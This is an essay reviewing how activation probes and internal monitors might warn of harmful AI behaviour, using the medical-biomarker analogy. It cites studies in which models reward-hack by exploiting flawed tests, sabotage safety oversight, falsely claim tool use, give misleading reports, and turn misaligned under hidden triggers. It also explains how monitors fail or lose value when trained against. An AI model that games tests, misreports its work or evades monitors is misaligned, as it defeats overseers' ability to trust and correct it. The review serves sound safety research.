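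The sentiment result is weaker than it may seem. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and a single copy that matches the trained network raises the p-value to 0.095. The trained network's advantage also grew in later layers, where a test with more copies might have found a real difference.

Choosing the best of many probes can also create a false finding. Suppose researchers try 32 useless probes, unrelated to one another, on a test with 27 positive and 27 negative examples, the size of Bajwa and Poesio's smaller deception set. The best probe would have an AUROC of about 0.66 by chance. A model's layers resemble one another, so trying a single probe at 32 layers would inflate the best score less. Bajwa and Poesio avoided this problem by using only the training data to choose the detection layer.

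A good score on held-out data doesn't rule out other explanations. With thousands of coordinates and a few hundred examples, many different directions separate the classes equally well but may classify new data differently. Méloux and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how uncertain an explanation is and to test it against specific alternatives. They call beating a network with random weights a very low bar. Other tests can use shuffled labels or randomly rotated activations.

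Al Zami and colleagues used a different control, also easy to apply to a safety probe, in which they scored the same replies with 1,000 random directions in the trained model. On the false denials of knowledge, 2.5% of these directions had an AUROC above 0.926. The lies and honest replies differ so much in wording that a random direction will sometimes separate them by luck, though it is just as likely to rank them in reverse. An AUROC of 0.936 is therefore much less impressive than a comparison with 0.5 suggests.

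The researchers also applied this kind of test to their own method. Adding ten new characters, chosen for how they handle knowledge, had raised the average AUROC of their character direction by 0.101. When they instead added randomly chosen characters to random directions, the gain was at least as large about one time in six. They concluded that they could not credit the improvement to their choice of characters.

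### Does a useful probe have to be causal?

A probe can be useful as an alarm even if its direction has no effect on behaviour. An amyloid scan can identify people at higher risk whether or not removing the amyloid would help them, and a developer choosing which conversations to review needs only a score that is higher for the bad ones. Cooney and colleagues call this the "weak hope" for lie detectors. They argue that a detector could help auditors even if it picks up something that accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour, because the aim is to prevent harm. They consider the "strong hope", that a detector could support confident claims about what a model believes, well out of reach for current methods.

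McKenzie and colleagues show how an imperfect probe can be useful. Their probe scores every conversation, and a language model that needs more compute checks the ones the probe is least certain about. For a given amount of compute, the combination did better than either monitor alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes. False alarms do less harm in such a system, since they trigger another check instead of blocking a user.

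This is a good argument for using probes as filters, but it doesn't apply to a probe whose correlate disappears in use. The truth probes failed when someone added the word "not", and some of the deception probes ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies on a new dataset. Developers therefore need to test a probe on material like the traffic it will monitor and compare it with a classifier that reads only the text. If the text classifier does equally well, the probe may still be worth using because it takes less compute. But there is then no evidence from the comparison that the probe can detect deception that the text doesn't reveal, which is one of the main reasons for looking inside the model.

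## Have internal measurements warned of harmful behaviour before behavioural tests did?

Some internal measurements have changed while the standard behavioural test still detected nothing, but there is little evidence so far that they give more warning than cheaper tests would. The AI counterpart of amyloid in a healthy person would be a signal inside a model that passes its tests but behaves harmfully later or under other conditions.

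A warning can be early in three senses. The signal may appear in training before the behaviour does. It may appear earlier in a conversation than the behaviour, while the model is still reading the request or working out its answer. Or it may be present in a finished model before anyone puts that model in the situation that triggers the behaviour. A probe that fires just before a model lies could be used to stop that lie, but it would not have warned the developer during training.

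### The toxic persona feature

Much of this research concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security holes, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the internal change behind this in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. From 2.1 million features, they selected those whose activation rose most after fine-tuning on bad data, then used steering to test which affected behaviour. A "toxic persona" feature, which responds most to the speech of morally questionable characters, had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting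 it made misaligned models behave better.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad answers. Their behavioural test had 44 questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world, and another model graded the answers for malice. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples were bad for subtly wrong health advice, and once 75% were bad for insecure code. In both cases, the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad and the test score was still 0%.

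However, this result compares separate models trained on different shares of bad data, not one model over time. Wang and colleagues did not train the 5% models further to see whether they became malicious. Similarly, a blood marker might be raised in people with low exposure to a poison, while only those with high exposure are ill. That finding would make the marker worth studying, but wouldn't show how many people with a raised marker later fall ill.

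The feature may also have risen first because it is the more sensitive measure. Its average activation can shift slightly without changing any answers, and a model that gives no malicious answers in 400 tries could still have a true rate as high as about 0.75%.

An easier test might have given the same warning. When the OpenAI researchers raised the share of insecure code, the model's score on a test for writing vulnerable code rose above its baseline before its scores on tests of broader misbehaviour did. The feature would improve on that test as an early warning only if its activation rose even sooner.

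In another experiment, the feature seems to have detected a problem that already existed. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tasks, for instance by changing the tests that check the code. The resulting model scored 0% on the 44 questions, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model that had not learned to cheat. In other tests, it was also more likely to sabotage safety oversight and to claim it had used tools it didn't have. An auditor would want to know this, but the signal didn't precede the behaviour, which the 44 questions didn't measure.

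The feature can also miss cases. Some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave misaligned answers while the feature's activation hardly changed. Those models were also somewhat incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think a different process was involved. Similarly, an amyloid scan misses people with PART.

### Following models through training

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, did follow models over time. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and saved a copy, called a checkpoint, every ten steps. Before fine-tuning, they had computed a difference-of-means direction for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. At each checkpoint they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the activations had moved along each direction. A regression fitted on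 earlier runs predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements, and a prediction above 6% raised an alarm.

On 468 checkpoints from 36 new runs, the monitor missed only 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones. But it rarely gave advance notice. The alarm came before the behavioural test crossed 6% in four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. This isn't surprising, because the researchers fitted the monitor to the current rate of misaligned answers, not a future one.

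The monitor raised only five false alarms, all in runs that later became dangerous, so they could fairly be called early warnings. It raised none in the 12 runs that stayed safe, but those runs all used the same dataset, which makes them a narrow test. A separate experiment compared training on safe and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Safe training moved one model's activations 72% as far as dangerous training did, yet the monitor flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints across all four models.

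The monitor also did much better than the training loss (the model's error on its training examples), which missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints. The monitor can't be more accurate than the behavioural test, because that test defines the right answer. Nghiem and colleagues recommend it as a low-compute way to decide when to run the full test. But on a larger Qwen model, the version of the monitor that had done best missed every dangerous checkpoint until the researchers recalibrated it. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

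Frequent behavioural testing may be good enough where it is practical. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models every five steps during a 40-step fine-tuning on insecure code. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before emergent misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases with misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it completely while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

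Other internal signals have been less reliable. Earlier work had reported that the direction of a model's adapter, the small set of weights that fine-tuning changes, turned sharply around the time misalignment emerged. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model alternately on harmful and safe financial advice and measured the adapter's direction. It turned sharply at about step 200 of the first harmful phase but not in the later phases. They conclude that such turns do not consistently match changes in behaviour.

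### A long lead before reward hacking

The longest advance warnings come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training reinforces those that score well. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems with flawed automatic tests, which allowed reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task. One way to cheat was to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the correct answer succeeded. A complete set of tests, not used in training, showed which solutions worked.

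At each checkpoint, the researchers looked for three abilities, both in the activations and by asking the model directly about a fixed set of solutions. The table gives the training step at which each ability became detectable. Sustained cheating, defined as cheating in at least 25% of solutions at two checks in a row, began at about step 164.

| Ability | In activations | In answers to direct questions |
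|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a solution is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predict whether the flawed tests will accept it | 43 | 47 |
| Work out how to exploit the tests | 96 | 103 |

The first two abilities aren't harmful, since any good programmer can tell whether code works and guess what a test will check. The third is more specific to cheating, and it appeared in the activations 68 steps before cheating became common. But some cheating had started much earlier, and in one of the paper's examples the model uses the equal-to-anything trick at step 40. A developer with the complete tests could have seen this directly.

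The activation directions also depended on hindsight. Beigi and colleagues computed them at step 200, when cheating was well established, and applied them to the earlier checkpoints. A developer watching a first run would not have had them at step 96. Directions from one run might work on the next, but this has to be tested.

Questioning the model gave warning only four to seven steps later than reading its activations did. The answers also helped predict future cheating beyond what the current rate of cheating could. Among checkpoints that cheated less than 5% of the time, those with the lowest scores on the questions were cheating 5% of the time 20 steps later, and those with the highest scores 37%. This is good evidence of an early indicator, but the indicator is a set of questions, which requires no access to the model's internals. All 200 checkpoints in the comparison preceded an onset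 of sustained cheating, so the comparison can't show how often a high score is a false alarm.

Developers may be able to predict reward hacking before training starts. *SimHack* (2026) describes a simulator that uses a model's behaviour to predict when the hacking will begin under a given training plan. Its median error was 11.3%, or about 19 steps for an onset at step 164. An internal signal would have to improve on such forecasts to justify the extra work.

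### Before the model acts

Within one conversation, a probe can easily give an early warning, because it can be run on the request before the model has written anything. The probes by McKenzie and colleagues and by Oldfield and colleagues can do this, but they classify the request and don't predict what the model will do.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tried to detect reward hacking while a model was reasoning. They fine-tuned two versions each of Llama, Qwen and Falcon, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking, and trained classifiers to tell the two versions' activations apart at every token. In Llama, the classifiers' reward-hacking score was high early in the reasoning and then fell. In Qwen, it rose towards the end. Falcon's pattern depended on how much of its training data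 showed reward hacking.

A high score at the start of Llama's reasoning may mean only that the reward-hacking version is running. It doesn't show that this particular answer will be a hack, because the training labels identified versions of the model, not individual answers. Wilhelm and colleagues compared their monitor with GPT-4o's judgements of single answers, and the two often agreed, but they averaged the monitor's score over the whole answer, which is possible only after the model has finished. To measure the warning time, they would need to predict from only the first part of the reasoning whether the answer will be a hack, and check whether a monitor that reads the same words does as well.

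### Before the trigger arrives

A model can pass a behavioural test because the test never creates the situation in which the model misbehaves. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on ordinary chat mixed with 20% insecure code. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when the system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also found misalignment mostly in contexts that matched the training data, with no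 considerable increase on broader tests.

Dubiński and colleagues found some misalignment of this kind with only 5% insecure code, and OpenAI's toxic persona feature had already risen at that share. The OpenAI models may therefore have scored zero because the 44 questions contained no trigger, and the feature may have detected a fault that was already there. This is only a possibility, because the two teams mixed their data differently and Dubiński and colleagues measured no internal features. Researchers could test it by measuring the feature on the standard questions in many such models before trying the triggers.

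The experiment by Beigi and colleagues comes closer to a direct test. At about step 180, when the model was cheating 40% of the time, they switched to rewarding only solutions that passed the complete tests. Cheating fell to 3%, but the score from the direct questions hardly changed. When they brought back the flawed tests 80 steps later, sustained cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The signal therefore persisted while the behaviour was almost absent. But the developer already knew that this model had cheated, which alone would have been a reason to expect a relapse. The score also stayed high in a copy of the model trained on tests with all three known loopholes closed. The score seems to measure whether the model knows how to cheat, but whether it will cheat depends on the opportunity.

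Internal measurements might also help testers find the triggers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured, before any fine-tuning, how close each test prompt's activations were to those of the harmful training examples. In all 12 settings, prompts that were further away were less likely to draw misaligned answers after training. This is a forecast, since the measurement came before the behaviour existed. However, the method requires knowing which training examples are harmful, and the obvious alternative, comparing the texts themselves, would take less work.

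### Is there a disease course to be early in?

Amyloid counts as an early sign of Alzheimer's because researchers have followed many people with the disease and found roughly the same order of events. AI models differ in design, data and training methods, any of which can change with the next model. A signal that came 68 steps before cheating in one kind of run might come after it in another, so it may not count as early in general.

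Good evidence supports this objection. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that fine-tuning on example answers changed a model's alignment much faster than reinforcement learning did. The timing also depends on the kind of misbehaviour. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models learned early in training to exploit a grader's preference for a certain tone or certain words, and learned later to praise their own answers. *SimHack* reports that a model's initial tendency to hack isn't enough to predict when hacking starts, which also depends on the training plan and on chance.

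The best reply is that an early indicator's timing only has to hold within a stated context of use, as with a medical biomarker. Here, the context would be a particular model family, training method and behaviour. Developers can test an indicator within that context in a way doctors can't, by training many copies of a model from the same starting point, letting some of them go wrong, and counting how often the signal came before the harmful behaviour and how often the behaviour never followed.

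Models may also have more in common than the objection assumes. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found that directions for traits such as "evil" formed within the first 0.22% of a model's initial training and could still steer the finished model. They found a similar pattern in a second model with different training data. Well-behaved models have these directions too, so finding one is not a warning, but it gives researchers something stable to measure. Nghiem and colleagues also found that a single direction accounted for 78.6% of the variation in how fine-tuning moved their four models along the seven traits.

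This reply works well for a developer who repeatedly fine-tunes the same model in similar ways, but it is much weaker for a new model trained by a new method, because nobody has yet seen what happens after the signal appears.

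## How could a probe be tested as a substitute for harmful behaviour?

Developers could test a probe by making many different training changes, measuring how much each one shifts the probe's average score and the rate of harmful behaviour, and checking whether the shift in score predicts the shift in behaviour. This is the trial-level association that researchers look for in drug trials. The AUROCs reported for deception probes measure how well a probe ranks individual runs, so they don't measure this association.

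The comparison with medicine depends on what counts as a patient, a treatment and a trial:

| Drug trial | Test of a probe |
|---|---|
| Patient | One run of a model, or one trained copy of a model |
| Treatment | A change in training method or training data |
| Trial | A comparison of model versions before and after the change |
| Marker, such as amyloid on PET | The average probe score on a fixed set of inputs |
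| Outcome, such as the CDR-SB | The measured rate of harmful behaviour |
| Class of drugs, such as amyloid antibodies | A class of similar training changes |

The equivalent of a patient can be a run or a trained copy of the model, depending on the question. Someone deciding which conversations to review needs to compare runs, but someone judging a training change needs to compare trained copies, because training is partly random and a second copy trained on the same data may behave differently. Ten thousand runs of one copy measure that copy precisely, but they are like examining one patient ten thousand times. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of misbehaviour caused by fine-tuning, trains one copy per configuration and states that its confidence intervals therefore leave out variation between copies.

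The choice of unit can reverse the answer. In this invented example, a developer applies a different training change to each of three models:

| Model | Average probe score | Harmful runs |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 before, 8 after | 1.0% before, 0.4% after |
| Y | 30 before, 26 after | 3.0% before, 2.6% after |
| Z | 50 before, 44 after | 5.0% before, 4.8% after |

Suppose that in all six versions, every harmful run scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUROC for runs is 1. Across the six versions, the average score and the rate of harm have a correlation of 0.995, so the probe also ranks models well. But across the three training changes, the reduction in score and the reduction in harm have a correlation of −1. A developer who picks the change that lowers the score most will therefore pick the one that reduces harm least.

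### Trial-level surrogacy for product evaluations

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) applies trial-level surrogacy to products built on language models, such as customer support agents. Before releasing a new version, a company usually scores it on a set of test tasks, often with another language model as the judge. The company can also run a slower A/B test, in which it gives users the old or new version at random and compares the results. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asks when the score is good enough for the company to skip the A/B test.

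The paper separates four kinds of validity. The last column extends them to probes:

| Level | What researchers compare | Evidence for an evaluation score | Possible counterpart for a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Single outputs | The judge agrees with human labels | A high AUROC on labelled runs |
| Cross-system | Whole models | A benchmark ranks models as people do | Models with higher average scores misbehave more |
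| Unit | Users within one experiment | The score fully captures the effect on each user's outcome | The probe score fully captures a training change's effect on behaviour |
| Trial | Changes to the system | Effects on the score predict effects on the outcome | Effects on the probe score predict effects on behaviour |

Schultzberg studies evaluation scores, not activation probes, so applying the results to probes is an inference. The empirical results may not carry over, but the mathematics should, since it requires only each change's effect on some measure and on some outcome.

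Schultzberg proves that unit-level and trial-level surrogacy are independent with an example of each without the other. In the first, a change raises the score by δ, which is 1 or 2, and each extra unit of score alters the outcome by c/δ, where c is 1 or −1. The change affects the outcome only through the score, so Prentice's full capture holds exactly. The total effect on the outcome is δ × c/δ = c. If δ and c are independent, a change that raises the score by 2 is just as likely to do harm as one that raises it by 1.

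In the second example, each change adds the same amount to the score and the outcome, so its effect on the score always shows whether it helps. The score and the outcome also each have their own random noise. Full capture fails because a single user's score is a noisy reading, so knowing whether the user had the new version still helps to predict the outcome.

Even if researchers proved that a harmful behaviour always works through the state a probe measures, the effect of one unit of that state could differ between training changes, as in the first example. The probe would still be a poor way to choose between those changes.

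### How noise hides a relationship

Effects on both the score and the outcome are estimates, and errors in either one make the relationship look weaker. Schultzberg's main example is a support agent whose evaluation score has a true trial-level R² of 0.6 with the rate at which customers' problems get solved. True effects on the score have a variance of 4, and measurement error adds 1, so only 4/5 of the observed variance is real. True effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09 and measurement error adds another 0.09, so only half is real. The R² that the company would observe is

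0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

The remedy is to subtract the error variances from the observed variances. The squared covariance in this example is 0.216. Dividing it by the product of the observed variances gives 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24, and dividing by the product of the corrected ones gives 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6. The correction works only if the errors in the two measurements are independent. When Schultzberg simulated errors with a correlation of 0.5, the corrected estimate averaged 0.98 instead of 0.6.

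With an R² of 0.6, most decisions still require an A/B test. Schultzberg's version of the surrogate threshold effect is the smallest improvement in score at which the chance of no benefit is at most 10%. This threshold is 2.94 percentage points here, and 14% of changes exceed it. Another 6% score badly enough to reject, and the company must A/B test the remaining 80%.

Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a media site that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. After exclusions, 183 headline changes remained. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. The threshold was 134 points, and the largest possible improvement on the scale is 100, so every change still needed a direct test.

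The Upworthy result is weak evidence against evaluation scores in general, because Schultzberg chose a judge that measured something other than clicks, and a headline can attract clicks by withholding the article's point. The result does show that a precise measure can be useless for predicting effects, and that the method then sends everything to a direct test.

### A protocol for probes

A comparable test of a probe could have seven steps:

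1. Name one harmful behaviour and one class of training changes.
2. Fix the probe and the test inputs, then measure the probe score and the behaviour before and after each change.
3. Run the same procedure on a positive control, where the behaviour is known to be present, and on sham changes.
4. Correct the results for measurement noise.
5. Estimate the trial-level R², the slope and the surrogate threshold effect, which here is a minimum fall in the probe score.
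6. Test the predictions on a kind of training change that played no part in the estimates.
7. Once the probe is in use, give a random share of the versions it approves the full behavioural test.

### Choosing the behaviour and the class of changes

Researchers must be able to label the outcome reliably, which is difficult for deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. As Cooney and colleagues also noted, a false statement may reflect a changed belief or a learned reflex instead of a lie, and it may also be role-play. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. It may be planning to mislead its owner, or it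 may have learned that whining opens the door.

One way to distinguish these cases is to change the situation slightly, for instance by making the owner visibly sceptical, and see whether the behaviour changes. Smith and colleagues recommend similar tests for models but doubt they will be enough. A first validation would be easier with a behaviour that leaves a record, such as an agent telling a user it did something that its log shows it didn't do. The result would apply only to false reports and not to deceptive intent.

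Developers must also define the class of training changes before looking at the results, because pooling two classes can create a relationship that exists in neither. Schultzberg gives an example with two classes. In each, effects on the score and the outcome both have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, so R² is zero. But the average effect on both measures is −3 in one class and +3 in the other. Pooling the classes gives variances of 10 and a covariance of 9, so R² is 9²/(10 × 10), or 0.81.

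This could easily happen with probes. Fine-tuning on harmful advice might raise both the probe score and the rate of misbehaviour, while fine-tuning on mathematics raises neither. A probe that only distinguished the two kinds of training would have a high pooled R², but a developer couldn't use it to determine which of two advice datasets was safer.

Training methods can also differ greatly in how much they change a model's activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared activations before and after further training using cosine similarity, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The similarity was at least 0.9998 in the available models trained with reinforcement learning, but 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation, which here means fine-tuning on another model's written reasoning. A probe validated on models trained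 with one method may therefore be applied to quite different activations in models trained with the other.

### Does the probe still measure the same thing afterwards?

A before-and-after comparison assumes that a given probe score means the same thing in both versions of the model. Tsatsos found some evidence for this. He trained probes on four base models (models without chat training) to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to a distilled version and a chat version of each. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on the original type of test changed by no more than 0.027.

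But AUROC can't detect a shift that affects all scores equally. If training added five points to every score, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same. The average score, which a trial-level test uses, would rise by five points even though behaviour hadn't changed.

Schultzberg analyses a similar problem with judges that are less accurate on one version than the other. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of good outputs and 95% of bad ones, and a new version raises the true share of good outputs by 2 points, to 65%. If the judge recognises only 87% of the new version's good outputs, the measured effect is

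0.85 × 2 − 0.03 × 65 = −0.25 points

where 0.85 is 0.90 + 0.95 − 1. A real improvement looks like a slight decline, and adding more test tasks only makes the wrong answer more precise.

When a probe targets rare behaviour, false positives are the greater danger. Suppose a training change halves the rate of harmful runs from 2% to 1%. The probe flags 90% of harmful runs in both versions, but its false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3%. It then flags 3.9% of all runs, up from 2.8%, so the safer model looks more dangerous. To detect this, developers need labelled samples from both versions so that they can estimate the probe's error rates for each.

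The outcome needs a common scale too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* divides each increase in bad behaviour by the room left for it to increase:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 10% to 19% and a rise from 60% to 64% both give a Δ of 0.1. The measure suits studies of how fine-tuning damages models, but it is less useful for judging improvements in rare behaviour. Halving a 2% rate gives a Δ of only about −0.01, so a ratio of the rates before and after would be more informative.

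### When harmful behaviour is rare

Rarer behaviours are harder to validate a probe against because their measured rates are noisier. Suppose 0.1% to 0.2% of runs are harmful, and the effects of different training changes on that rate have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. With 1,000 runs of each version, sampling error has about three times the variance of the real effects, so the real effects account for only a quarter of the observed variance. A true R² of 0.6 would then appear as 0.15 at most, even with a perfectly measured probe score. To raise the real effects' share of the variance to 80%, a developer would need about 12,000 runs of each version for every training change in the study.

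Better statistical methods can reduce the number of runs needed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each query will produce the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording whether it did. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines steering with established statistical methods for rare events to estimate how often a given input leads to harmful output.

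Both methods would help, but a forecast is an estimate, so the noise correction should include its error. In the steering method, if the researchers steered with the probe's own direction, the probe score and the estimated outcome would no longer be independent measurements.

The alternative is to test the model in situations where the behaviour is common. Some models in the AgentDecept tests gave misleading reports in about a quarter of runs, a rate that a few hundred runs can measure reasonably well. But a probe validated under pressure may not work in ordinary use, where the same behaviour may have other causes.

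### Positive controls and sham changes

If a probe fails a test, a positive control can help show whether the fault lies with the probe or the test. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered part of the internal computation of eight open models, then asked each model whether anything had changed. In sham runs, nothing was altered. The models' answers had an AUROC of about 0.5007, which is no better than guessing. Another model, fine-tuned to report such alterations, correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs in the same procedure. The procedure could therefore detect the ability, which makes the other models' results much stronger evidence that they lack it. A linear probe on the activations also detected the alterations, with an accuracy of 95.8% in one model and 75.0% in another.

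For a safety probe, developers could train copies of a model to show the behaviour at chosen rates, such as 5%, 20% and 50%, and check that both the probe score and the behavioural test result rise with the rate. For a sham comparison, they could train two copies on the same data with different random seeds and compare them as if the data had changed. Any average difference across many pairs would have to come from the procedure, and the spread of the differences would show how much noise to expect.

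The statistics also need a control. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) created an artificial score of known strength and confirmed that their method detected its value. Probe researchers could add an artificial marker with a true R² of 0.6 to their data and check that they recover roughly 0.6.

Passing these controls shows only that the procedure works, because a behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into half of a model's runs is much easier to detect than one that arises unintentionally.

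### Scores and labels that share evidence

A probe fitted to behaviour labels will correlate with those labels by construction, and testing it on held-out examples doesn't solve the problem if the labels are flawed. Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, describe a score meant to detect when two models disagree about refusing a request, using only the first 50 characters of each response. Its AUROC was 0.985 against labels based on keywords in the same 50 characters, but 0.592 against a judgement of the complete responses.

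The low figure in that example is uncertain because it depends on how the judge labels refusals. A controlled test with factual questions gives firmer evidence. With a 50-character excerpt, the score's AUROC was 0.184 higher when measured against the proxy labels than against the answers' actual correctness. With excerpts of 120 characters or more, the gap was at most 0.045.

The best protection is to test the probe against an outcome hidden from both the probe and its builders. Yan and colleagues had AI agents write tests for software bugs, and checked each test against a correct fix hidden from both the agent and the model judging its work. They then measured whether the judge's ratings added anything to the visible test result and the cost, which a developer would already know. Ratings from a 32-billion-parameter model raised the AUROC by 0.050. When the researchers included eight simple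 counts, such as how many files the agent had read, the gain fell to 0.020, and its interval narrowly included zero when they refitted the whole model.

Researchers should make the same comparison for probes. Tsatsos found that his probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on prompts similar to the training set. On prompts from other sources, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

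The monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built for emergent misalignment passes a weaker version of this check. They calibrated it with GPT-4o's judgements of misaligned answers. When they used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge instead, all 36 test runs kept the same labels. The monitor's predictions also had an R² of 0.827 with a separate safety score based on 140 other prompts. The monitor therefore doesn't depend on the quirks of one judge or set of questions, though language-model judges may share some errors.

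### How many changes, and what kind?

A reliable estimate may need hundreds of training changes. In Schultzberg's simulations with 200 changes, a true R² of 0.5, and as much noise as real variation in both measurements, the corrected estimate was typically off by about 0.17. Estimated thresholds were also unreliable in small samples. With 100 changes, about one dataset in five produced a rule whose error rate exceeded the intended 5%.

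Developers also need to record the changes they reject. If they run the behavioural test only on versions with good probe scores, the remaining scores vary less, and the noise correction can subtract too much. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a true R² of 0.6 then appears as 1.

Training models to misbehave is the quickest way to get hundreds of cases, but these models may not resemble those that go wrong naturally. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for finding hidden behaviours, points out that models that readily confess are a poor substitute for models that conceal their behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that interpretability results from models trained to misbehave depend strongly and unpredictably on how the models were trained, and proposes checking how natural their activations are.

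Minor features of the data, such as the length of examples, could also create a false relationship between a probe's score and the behaviour by affecting both. Rao and colleagues found that misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers equalised the lengths, the quick recovery disappeared.

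Public models offer a more natural sample. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 models that others had fine-tuned from Qwen3-14B or Gemma3-12B, mostly with no apparent connection to safety research. They compared how far each model and its original complied with 1,523 harmful requests. These before-and-after outcomes, from training changes made for ordinary reasons, are most of what a trial-level test requires.

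Yoshida and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether fine-tuning had made a model safer, riskier or neither in each category of harm. On new models, it was right 66.4% of the time for Qwen and 50.9% for Gemma. Always giving the most common answer from the training data would have scored 64.6% and 53.7%. The probe clearly beat this strategy on a measure that gives the three answers equal weight, so it did have some useful information. When the category of harm was also new, the probe was less accurate than the constant answer for both models. This probe predicts the direction of a change from a single version of the model, so the result isn't a direct test of the protocol. But it suggests that predicting the side effects of ordinary fine-tuning is much harder than recognising a deceptive prompt.

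Test models would be best used for the first estimates and natural ones for the final check. The final check should also include a kind of training change that the estimates left out. When Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitor without any of the three harmful-advice datasets, it missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports, it missed 68%. A monitor calibrated on adapter training still ranked checkpoints well when the researchers trained all of a model's weights (AUROC 0.92 to 0.93), but at the original threshold it missed about 22% of the dangerous ones.

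### Random audits

Once developers rely on a probe, they skip the behavioural test for versions with good scores, so they don't find out when the probe passes an unsafe one. Schultzberg proves that data from the remaining tests can't rule out any failure rate, however high, among the changes approved without a test.

A simulation shows how this could happen. Partway through, large improvements in the evaluation score stop producing better outcomes, as they might if a system had learned to exploit the evaluation. After that, 31% of the changes approved on the score alone have no benefit or do harm, well above the promised maximum of 10%. Monitoring only the changes that still go to a direct test detects the problem in 1.7% of runs. Also directly testing a random 40% of the approved changes detects it in 96% of runs, typically within three or four rounds of decisions.

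Audits are especially important if developers use the probe during training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that training a model on a probe's score can break the link between the score and the model's behaviour. For a severe harm, the audit should take place before release, because a company can withdraw a bad support agent more easily than it can undo a serious attack.

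### What developers can do that doctors can't

A developer can keep an exact copy of the old model and give both versions the same prompt. The developer can then see the marker values both with and without the treatment, which removes one of the main difficulties with principal stratification. Comparing the versions prompt by prompt also reduces noise. If their results have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, the variance of the estimated difference is 80% lower than with separate sets of prompts.

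Developers can also replay a run with one detail changed. *Probing is not enough*, a post proposing a validity audit for probes, describes a probe meant to detect whether a model is aware of being monitored. Removing a single tag from the prompts reduced the probe's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.50. Removing a random piece of text of the same length made little difference, so the probe had been detecting the tag.

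Measurement is also more complete in artificial networks. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) notes that researchers can record every neuron for as many inputs as they like, while neuroscientists can record only a limited number. An amyloid scan, by comparison, gives a blurred picture of one protein.

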